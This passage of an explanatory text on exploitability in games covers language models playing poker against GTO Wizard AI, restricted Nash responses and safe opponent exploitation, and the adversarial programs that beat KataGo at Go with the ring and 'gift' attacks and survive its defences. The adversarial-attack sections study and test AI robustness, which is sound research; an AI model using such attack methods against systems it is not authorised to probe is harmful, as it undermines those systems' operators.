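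Direct matches between the programs gave a similar ranking, so the two measures do not always conflict. Rudolph and colleagues still consider match results a poor substitute for exploitability, because the results can form cycles and different research teams test their programs against different opponents.

### Language models at the poker table

Nobody has calculated the exploitability of a language model at no-limit hold'em. Provost and colleagues measured how much such models lose to GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used a statistical correction that gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands.

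The best model in the test was GPT-5.3, which lost 160 mbb/g. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362 mbb/g. The models sometimes misread their own cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, reduced the losses further by giving models advice written by experienced players. Before each decision, ordinary software identifies the situation, selects the relevant advice and removes unreasonable actions. The model then chooses from the remaining actions. The table combines results from the two papers, all from play against GTO Wizard AI.

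| Player | Average loss (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| Slumbot | 194 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Always fold | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| Always call | 2,411 |

By this measure, GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill is clearly stronger than Slumbot, the last champion of the poker competition. GPT-5.3 without PokerSkill and Slumbot are too close to tell which is stronger.

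Vals AI's *Poker Agent* rates 17 models by their results against one another in 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. GPT-5.2 came first. This rating also measures average-case strength, but it depends on how well the models exploit each other's mistakes. With ten players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose.

Losses to GTO Wizard AI reveal only some of a player's weaknesses. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. The first is taking an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take, which loses chips even to an opponent who doesn't adapt. The second is taking reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, which loses nothing until an opponent notices and adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is a mistake of the second kind, and it breaks even on average against a random player.

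In poker, a strategy's worst-case loss can be much larger than its loss to a strong opponent. A strategy of always calling lost about 2.4 big blinds per hand to GTO Wizard AI. With the same starting chips, Lisý and Bowling's best response would win 50 big blinds per hand against it, about 20 times as much.

Provost and colleagues think the language models are probably highly exploitable too, because they vary their play too little. For example, when the opponent opens with a raise, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its best hands, so an opponent who knew this could then fold almost everything except its own best hands. PokerSkill may help, since its advice for the first round of betting includes how often to take each action. But the version without a language model always takes the first action on its list, which should make it easy to predict, yet it lost no more than GPT-5.5 did on its own.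 Provost and colleagues hope to add an opponent that adapts, which would let the benchmark measure exploitability too.

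## Poker agents that depart from equilibrium to win more

Poker programs that approximate an equilibrium are hard to beat, but they win only slightly against weak opponents. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, call this overly conservative. If an opponent always folds, for example, the most profitable reply is to raise every hand, but an equilibrium strategy still folds some bad hands. A program can win more by playing a best response to a model of its opponent. Departing from equilibrium to win more always carries some risk, and the amount depends on the method.

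### The restricted Nash response

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) imagine a player who has a good model of an earlier version of a rival program. The rival's designer has probably improved it since, so the player expects the new version to play about 75% of hands as before. It could play the other 25% in any way, including the way that most damages the player.

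Their solution, the restricted Nash response, is the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to that strategy. If u(s, t) is again the expected score of s against t, it is the strategy s that maximises

p × u(s, model) + (1 − p) × [ min over t of u(s, t) ]

This is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0. When p is 1, it is a best response to the model and has no protection if the model is wrong.

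The algorithms that find equilibria can also find this strategy. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes solving a larger game that opens with a random event only the opponent can see. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it can play freely. The first player's equilibrium strategy in the larger game is the restricted Nash response in the original one.

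No strategy that is at most as exploitable as the restricted Nash response wins more against the model. Johanson and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Let e be the exploitability of the restricted Nash response and v the minimax value. Its combined score is p times its score against the model, plus (1 − p) × (v − e). Suppose another strategy with exploitability of at most e scored more against the model. Against the opponent that the restricted Nash response faces, this strategy would score higher on the first term and no lower on the second. The restricted Nash response would then not be a best reply to that opponent, which contradicts its definition.

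*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed limiting exploitability and choosing the strategy within that limit that does best against the model. This takes too much computation in all but small games. Varying p produces strategies that are optimal in the same sense, with about as much computation as finding an equilibrium.

### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

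The opponent from the earlier example plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against this opponent, rock averages 0, paper +¼ and scissors −¼. A strategy's average score is therefore a quarter of the difference between how often it plays paper and how often it plays scissors.

Suppose the player will accept an exploitability of e. An opponent who always plays scissors wins by the amount that paper exceeds rock, so paper can exceed rock by at most e. An opponent who always plays paper wins by the amount that rock exceeds scissors, so that gap can also be at most e. The player gains most by using both allowances in full. With strategies written as (rock, paper, scissors), this gives

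(⅓, ⅓ + e, ⅓ − e), with an average score of e/2

At e = ⅓ the player has stopped playing scissors altogether. Any further paper has to replace rock, which was the protection against scissors. The best strategy is then

(½ − e/2, ½ + e/2, 0), with an average score of (1 + e)/8

The trade-off curve therefore consists of two straight lines that meet at (⅓, ⅔, 0).

| Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Average score | Worst case | Best choice when p is |
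|---|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | below 2/3 |
| (⅓, ⅔, 0) | +1/6 | −1/3 | between 2/3 and 8/9 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1/4 | −1 | above 8/9 |

We can find the switching points by putting each strategy's two scores into the formula for the restricted Nash response. Uniform play gets 0 whatever p is. The middle strategy gets p/6 − (1 − p)/3, or p/2 − 1/3, which beats uniform play when p is above 2/3. Always-paper gets p/4 − (1 − p), or 5p/4 − 1, which overtakes the middle strategy at p = 8/9. So a player who is 60% confident in the model should ignore it and play uniformly, because the formula gives the worst-case score the other 40% of the weight.

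The first third of a point of exploitability brings two-thirds of the possible gain in average score. Beyond that, the same increase in average score adds four times as much exploitability as before.

A simpler compromise is to play always-paper with probability m and uniformly otherwise, which gives an average score of m/4 and an exploitability of m. With m at ⅓, it has the same worst case as the middle strategy but half the average score, 1/12 instead of 1/6. The mixture is (2/9, 5/9, 2/9), so it still plays scissors in two rounds out of nine, which does badly against an opponent who favours rock. Those rounds give it more protection than it needs against an opponent who always plays paper, since that opponent only breaks even. The middle strategy gives up this extra protection for a higher average score.

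### The same trade-off measured in poker

Johanson and colleagues measured the trade-off in limit hold'em, using a simplified game with about 6.5 billion states. They modeled each opponent by watching it play, typically for five million hands, and counting how often it took each action with each group of cards. Computing a response took less than a day.

The curves bend the same way as in rock-paper-scissors. A full best response to the model could lose several thousand mbb/g in the worst case. Lowering p slightly removed much of that exploitability and reduced winnings only a little.

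They then chose p for each opponent so that the response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/g, and played these responses in the full game. In the table, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 are early programs based on approximate equilibria. A60 and A80 are failed attempts at exploitative programs, each exploitable for more than 1,000 mbb/g. All figures are winnings in mbb/g.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted Nash response | Approximate best response |
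|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |

Against PsOpti4, the restricted response gained about half of the extra winnings available to the best response. Against A80 it gained only a quarter, but that was still seven times what the near-equilibrium program won.

The limit of 100 mbb/g applied only in the simplified game. The responses may have been more exploitable in the full game, but nobody could check this until 2011, when it became practical to calculate exploitability exactly.

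Larger games need a different method, because programs for them look only a few actions ahead and can't solve the whole game in advance. Milec and colleagues found that existing robust responses fail when combined directly with this kind of search. Their modified version computes a response during play and lets the user choose how robust it should be. Their methods did better than earlier ones against Slumbot, a former competition champion.

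### When the model is wrong

A best response can lose heavily to an opponent it was not designed for, even a weak one. Johanson and colleagues played each of their seven best responses against all the other programs. Six of the seven lost to A60, although a near-equilibrium program beats A60 comfortably. The seventh, designed to beat A60, lost 701 mbb/g to A80, almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. Averaged over all eight opponents, including the one each was designed for, the best responses scored between −148 and +3 mbb/g. The restricted responses averaged between +43 and +78, and the near-equilibrium program averaged +56.

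Small errors in the opponent model matter too. Two of the opponents, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the same algorithm had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb/g from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 won. With restricted responses, the gap was only 6 mbb/g. The restricted method apparently exploits weaknesses that the two programs share, since weaknesses found in only one aren't worth the added exploitability.

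A program seldom has a model of the exact opponent it will meet. Johanson and colleagues therefore built an adaptive player that started with responses to four known opponents and chose among those responses according to its results during a 1,000-hand match. They tested it against two unfamiliar programs, BluffBot and Monash, which other teams had entered in the 2006 competition. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it used restricted responses, but did poorly when it used best responses. Even against the four known opponents, its success with best responses came entirely from matches against A80.

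A program can also build its model more cautiously. The method in Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, starts by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, as if the program had already seen it do so for a certain number of hands. Suppose that number is 10, and the equilibrium strategy raises half the time in some situation. If the opponent then raises in 6 of the first 20 hands, the program estimates its raising rate as

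(0.5 × 10 + 6) / (10 + 20) = 37%

The program has no information about which hands the opponent has stopped raising with, so it assumes they are the worst ones. It then plays a best response to the resulting model of the opponent. It won significantly more than a near-equilibrium strategy against several limit hold'em programs, including competition entrants, but the method doesn't limit how much it could lose if the model is wrong.

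### Opponents who set a trap

Some opponents mislead the model on purpose. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe an opponent who plays a certain way until the program tries to exploit it, then switches to exploiting the program. In rock-paper-scissors, playing rock half the time breaks even on average against uniform play, so the opponent can keep doing it until the program responds. If the program switches to always playing paper, the opponent can play scissors and win every round until the program changes its strategy again.

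A program that gambles only with its past winnings can still have a negative expected result over a whole match. Suppose it has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a game with a minimax value of zero, and it spends the next 50 rounds on a strategy that can lose at most $1 per round. If the opponent has been playing an equilibrium strategy all along, the $50 was luck, and departing from equilibrium could bring the program's expected result for the match below zero. Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded in 2011 that no program could exploit an opponent by departing from equilibrium and still guarantee the minimax value.

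### Risking only what the opponent has given away

They later found that this was wrong. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a program can keep the guarantee if it counts the average value of the opponent's mistakes rather than its own actual winnings. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that this works when the opponent gives "gifts". A strategy gives a gift if at least one of the program's equilibrium strategies would score more than the minimax value against it. For example, folding an unbeatable hand is a gift because it loses chips even against an equilibrium player.

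One of the algorithms keeps a running budget, k, of what the opponent has given away:

1. Start with k at zero.
2. Before each round, find a best response to the current model and calculate its exploitability.
3. If that is no more than k, play the best response. Otherwise, play an equilibrium strategy.
4. After the round, calculate the expected score of the chosen strategy against what the opponent did. Subtract the minimax value and add the difference, which may be negative, to k.

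In poker, the program sees only how the opponent played one hand, so in step 4 it assumes the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that did not come up. This prevents it from overestimating the gift. The version Jeary and Turrini describe also needs to see the opponent's cards at the end of each hand.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "pass", that loses to the other three. The program starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the opponent passes. The program's expected score for that round is 1, so k rises to 1 and the program can risk playing paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent plays scissors, k falls to 0 and the program returns to equal probabilities. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2.

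The budget can never become negative. A strategy with an exploitability of at most k scores at least v − k, so the worst possible round reduces k to exactly zero. The budget is also the sum of all the differences so far:

k after T rounds = (total expected score) − T × v ≥ 0

The total expected score is therefore at least T × v, which is what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. An opponent can still set a trap, but it can't expect to win back more than it gave away.

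### Games without gifts

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy breaks even against uniform play. The budget therefore never rises above zero, and the program always plays uniformly. It would have to accept some risk of loss to exploit an opponent.

McCracken and Bowling's 2004 algorithm does this by adding a small allowance to the budget before every round. In rock-paper-scissors the allowance is 1 point in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. Over a 1,000-round match these add up to about 7.5 points, which is the most the program can lose on average. The allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so in a long enough match the average score per round is at least the minimax value.

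They tested the method on the 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents in Billings's first contest. The algorithm limited how often it played the move each program recommended. Fifteen of the programs scored significantly higher with the limit, and none scored significantly lower. All 24 had positive totals with the limit, including five whose totals were negative without it. The weakest programs improved the most because their predictions failed most often.

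A more recent approach caps the total loss however long the match lasts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that a program can do this and still learn to exploit its opponent, even if it sees only the results of the moves it makes. The safe strategy it starts from has to use every move at least some of the time, as uniform play does.

Nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy for large poker games such as no-limit hold'em, so Jeary and Turrini instead measure the budget against the worst-case score of the program's starting strategy. The program can then exploit opponents without making its worst case any worse.

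That is a weak guarantee if the worst case is already bad. The no-limit tournament programs that group similar hands could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g, so the method would let a similar program lose that much. Such a program would also add more than three big blinds to its budget on every hand just by breaking even, even if its opponent made no mistakes. Jeary and Turrini tested their algorithms only on simplified forms of poker, where the algorithms increased winnings.

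### AlphaExploitem

Ganzfried (2025) writes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. AlphaExploitem, a poker agent from May 2026, uses a neural network that learns from experience how to adjust its play to what an opponent has done in earlier hands. Unlike the methods above, it doesn't calculate a response to an explicit model or keep a budget.

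*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) builds on AlphaHoldem, a 2022 program that treats each hand separately. One part of AlphaHoldem's network reads the cards and another reads the bets in the current hand. AlphaExploitem adds a third part, a transformer (the type of network that language models use), which reads every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent. The transformer condenses each past hand into a short list of numbers, then combines those lists into a description of the opponent.

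The agent trained with PPO, the standard learning method mentioned earlier, against three pools of opponents:

- **A league** of its own strongest past versions, which pushes it towards sound play.
- **Hand-written weak players** with fixed habits. In Leduc, the miniature form of hold'em, there were eight, including one that raises 95% of the time, one that always calls and one that nearly always folds.
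- **A larger collection of its past versions**, which have more varied weaknesses and can adapt to the agent's play.

In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the eight weak players, compared with about 0.5 for an AlphaHoldem-style agent that trained only in the league. It also did better than an agent that trained against the new opponents but could not see earlier hands.

The table gives the final results in big blinds per hand. The new players are 12 that the agent did not face in training. The last row gives the average, across players, of what a best response to each would win.

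| Strategy | Against the 8 familiar players | Against the 12 new players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem with its record of past hands hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Hiding the record of past hands from the agent halved its winnings, so much of its advantage comes from adapting to the opponent. The agent won slightly more from the new players than from the familiar ones, but the new players were easier to exploit. It won about 72% of what a best response would have won against the familiar players and 60% against the new ones. The new players were variations on the same styles, so this is a fairly easy test of how well the agent handles unfamiliar opponents.

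In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, it won 0.38 big blinds per hand from the familiar players. An equilibrium strategy won 0.08, and the AlphaHoldem-style agent won about 0.03.

Murgoci and colleagues also played AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, where it came close to breaking even. They take this as evidence that the agent recognises strong opponents and plays soundly against them. The result does not show that AlphaExploitem has low exploitability, because an equilibrium player does not try to exploit its opponents.

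Their results for Kuhn poker include a clear example, a weak player called the "nit" that bets or calls only with a king, the highest card. It breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, but a best response would win 0.25 big blinds per hand from it, mainly by betting and making it fold its other cards.

Murgoci and colleagues don't report a best response to AlphaExploitem, so its exploitability is unknown. Leduc is small enough to compute an exact best response to a fixed strategy, but AlphaExploitem's strategy changes with what it has seen. The worst-case opponent might therefore use some hands to teach it a false pattern and later hands to exploit its response. All the weak players in the Leduc tests kept the same habits. The agent faced adaptive opponents in training, which may have taught it some caution, but without a budget like Ganzfried and Sandholm's it has no guaranteed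 limit on its losses. Training a new opponent against a copy of the agent with fixed weights and its memory left on would at least give a lower bound on its exploitability.

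## KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals and loses to a weak adversary

KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs in the world, but it loses almost every game to a program that a novice can beat. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround territory and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. David Wu, a computer scientist, published KataGo in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves in much the same way as Leela Chess Zero. It searches more deeply when it is allowed more visits per move.

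### KataGo's average-case strength

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the best KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits of search it played better than any human. They estimated its rating at 512 visits to be about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human. Under the Elo formula, that difference gives KataGo an expected score of about 98% against that player.

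That rating comes from a chain of comparisons. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and matches between programs connect ELF OpenGo to KataGo. The method assumes that ratings stay consistent along the chain, but that assumption fails for the adversary that Wang and colleagues later trained.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received the handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper's report on the second game, values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

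Shin lost the first game badly, then won the other two by 4½ and 11½ points. Both margins were smaller than the head start, so KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin won the last game by avoiding fights and protecting territory. This was ordinary good play, very different from the adversary's method.

### Training an opponent against a fixed KataGo

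Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, whose network they kept fixed. The adversary started with a random network and played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Leela's odds bots learned similarly, but by playing against programs that imitated people.

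The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo that did not search, because a beginner that always loses has little to learn from. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game and lost it under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits. One earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random legal moves.

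The researchers added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The table gives the second adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary itself used only 600 visits per move.

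| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

### What the win rate and the training cost measure

The adversary is an approximate best response, like the opponents that researchers trained against poker programs. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the players take each colour equally often. The minimax value is then ½. KataGo scored 0.027 against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is at least

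0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473

The maximum exploitability is 0.5, so by this measure KataGo is hardly better than a program that resigns every game. As with Schmid's two chess programs, the difference between them is how hard it is to find a winning strategy against each.

Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,900 such days, so the adversary used about 14% as much computing. Most of its improvement came before the end of training. Against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits, the adversary won 65% of games after using 4.7% as much computing as KataGo's training, 94% after 7.6% and 96% after 14%.

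Wang and colleagues gave the adversary less than the full knowledge that exploitability assumes. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but it could not inspect the network's weights. An opponent with more knowledge or more training might win more often.

For the same reason, the lower win rate at ten million visits does not prove that KataGo is less exploitable there. The adversary had trained against at most 131,072 visits, and it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search. Extra search does help, though. Researchers tested ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them.

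The adversary partly adapted to this. After training against versions of KataGo that searched more, it set traps that took longer to complete. An average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture, up from 6.4. The researchers also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

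### A cycle that no rating can predict

The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, which is roughly novice level. It played these games as if its opponents were KataGo, which may have hurt its results. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary's method often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

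The results therefore form a cycle. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo.

The Elo formula can't describe this. It gives a player who is D points ahead odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Rating differences add up, so the odds multiply:

odds that A beats C = (odds that A beats B) × (odds that B beats C)

The adversary beats KataGo at odds of about 36 to 1. Suppose KataGo beats an amateur at odds of 1,000 to 1, which is probably too low. The formula then predicts that the adversary will beat the amateur at 36,000 to 1, but the amateur usually wins. The adversary's results against KataGo place it about 620 rating points above a program that is already far stronger than any human, yet it performs like a novice against people.

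No choice of the three ratings solves the problem, because the differences around the cycle always add up to zero, so the three predicted odds must multiply to 1. The actual odds here are all above 1, so their product is too. If each player beat the next equally often and they all played the same number of games, the best fit would give all three the same rating and predict even odds in every game.

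The adversary also exploits the same weakness in programs it never trained against, but wins less often. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, at settings that are probably superhuman. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the research team pointed out that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, within the top 250.

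### People can use the method too

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional given that handicap would expect to beat any opponent. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits per move.

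Other players have since used the method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt, so it is a general strategy rather than a fixed sequence of moves that confuses one network. It still requires skill, because the player must keep the rest of the board close enough for the capture to decide the game.

Wang and colleagues note that players on a public server can face the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it, which is a slow version of what the adversary did. Even so, people had played and studied with KataGo for years without finding this flaw.

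### Results against defended versions

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

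Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The second was a new program with a different kind of network. The table includes the earlier results from Wang and colleagues.

| Version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
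|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
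| Program with a different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took about 6% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, it learned to beat each adversary in most games, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But it did not learn to handle rings in general, and small changes to their size or to the stones inside were enough to fool it again. People find all the variations about equally easy to handle.

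The new adversary in the table was not part of the rounds. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. It learned to beat the defended program at 256 visits faster than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo, but it made little progress at 4,096 visits. The final adversary from the rounds did much better against deep search, but its training took 26% as much compute as the defended program's.

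Across the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find attacks with less computing or get programs to learn more from each one.

Several of the adversary's win rates in the table are below 50%. These give no positive lower bound on exploitability, because a program that scores 58% against an opponent is doing better than the minimax value of ½. Even the adversary's 56% win rate against the May 2024 network shows only that the network's exploitability is at least 0.06. These results still reveal a flaw, because an opponent this weak should win almost no games. For this reason, Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle as well as a high win rate. A cycle shows that the adversary is exploiting a particular weakness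 and isn't simply a better Go player.

### What causes the flaw

In the discussion of the LessWrong essay, Wu suggested a cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each step. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, the network has to count the empty points next to it, perhaps by passing running totals along the group. In a ring, the totals can keep going round, so the network counts the same points more than once and overestimates the group's safety. Large rings that matter probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so training gives the network little reason to learn a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

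To test whether convolutional networks cause the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The ring attack worked against this program too, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers now suspect that self-play training is responsible, since a program that plays only copies of itself seldom meets an opponent that would expose a mistake they all share. Wu's point about the rarity of rings also fits this explanation.

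Their newest target was the May 2024 network. KataGo has continued training since then, so current versions may be harder to exploit.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The title of the 2023 paper calls KataGo superhuman, and some readers objected to the word. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that Adam Gleave, who led the research, had struggled with the question and started saying "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

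The LessWrong essay goes further and argues that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. On this view, a program that repeatedly loses to an amateur is not superhuman, even if it beats professionals.

One commenter replied that a computer, not people, had really found the winning strategy, using several percent of KataGo's training budget and unlimited access to a copy of KataGo. Nobody has tested a human champion this way. The commenter doubted that a player would really have beaten Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, by querying a simulation of him millions of times and training a program against it.

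The essay compares this to normal preparation. Chess players study their opponents' games with computers, and if the computer finds a refutation of a favourite opening, the player who uses it still gets the win. Because a person can't memorise millions of games, the computer has to find an idea simple enough to learn, and the player has to apply it in new positions, which is what skill at the game consists of. But the essay accepts that if two odd opening moves made Carlsen have a stroke, playing them would not count as beating him at chess.

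They also disagreed about what such a search would find. The author expected Carlsen to have only weaknesses that another elite player could exploit. Others thought a champion might well have a blind spot that a weaker player could learn to exploit, since optical illusions and confidence tricks work on intelligent people. There is no direct evidence either way, because nobody can reset a champion's memory and replay the same game a million times.

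A human champion who fell for the ring trick once or twice would also work out what had gone wrong and change strategy, while KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it. The experiment measures the exploitability of a fixed strategy.

Top professionals are highly exploitable too, so exploitability alone doesn't settle the argument. ELF OpenGo won 20 straight games against four of them without having trained against any, which suggests that their exploitability was close to the maximum of 0.5. KataGo differs from these professionals in that it loses to a program that a novice can beat, whereas they lost to one that was better than them at nearly every part of the game.

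Tseng and colleagues use a standard they call human robustness, which doesn't require testing a champion. A program meets it if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a person would not make. KataGo and all the defended versions fail this test, since people can easily learn to avoid the ring trap.

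## What an ideal player should assume about its opponents

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that minimax strategies are perfect for defence but usually don't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. They thought a theory of attack would need essentially new ideas.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's view of probability was part of the difficulty in playing for a mistake, which requires some idea of how likely the mistake is. When they built their theory of utility, they insisted on treating a probability as a long-run frequency, in a passage that *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) quotes and rejects. On that view, nobody can give a probability that a stranger will choose rock in a single game, but minimax doesn't need one.

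In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory in which probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility given those beliefs. In 1982 the journal *Management Science* published a dispute about what this theory implies for games.

### Kadane and Larkey's argument

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that an opponent is one more thing to be uncertain about, like the weather. The player gives a probability q(t) to each strategy t that the opponent might use, then picks the strategy s that maximises

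sum over all t of q(t) × u(s, t)

To maximise expected payoff, a player who expects rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, should play paper. Uniform random play, the minimax strategy, maximises expected payoff only if the player thinks all three moves are equally likely, and then every other strategy does just as well. So in rock-paper-scissors, a player who maximises expected payoff never has a positive reason to prefer the minimax strategy.

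The rule also changes which features of a game matter. Conventional game theory treats two-player games very differently from games with more players, and zero-sum games very differently from others. Kadane and Larkey thought these distinctions lose most of their importance, since the player does the same calculation in every case. Whether the players meet once or many times becomes more important, presumably because earlier games are evidence about later ones. In *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, Levi (1998) summarises their view that players should use everything they know about how the others tend to behave, and that rational players who do this need not end up in an equilibrium.

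The rule doesn't include a method for forming beliefs, and a player with wrong beliefs can lose. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues built best responses to models of particular opponents. These programs won far more against those opponents than a near-equilibrium program did, but lost to others. Kadane and Larkey could fairly reply that the programs were overconfident, because each put all its probability on one model. A better player would have given some probability to other possibilities, but would still have had to decide which ones.

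### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi thought that game theory could supply the missing beliefs. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

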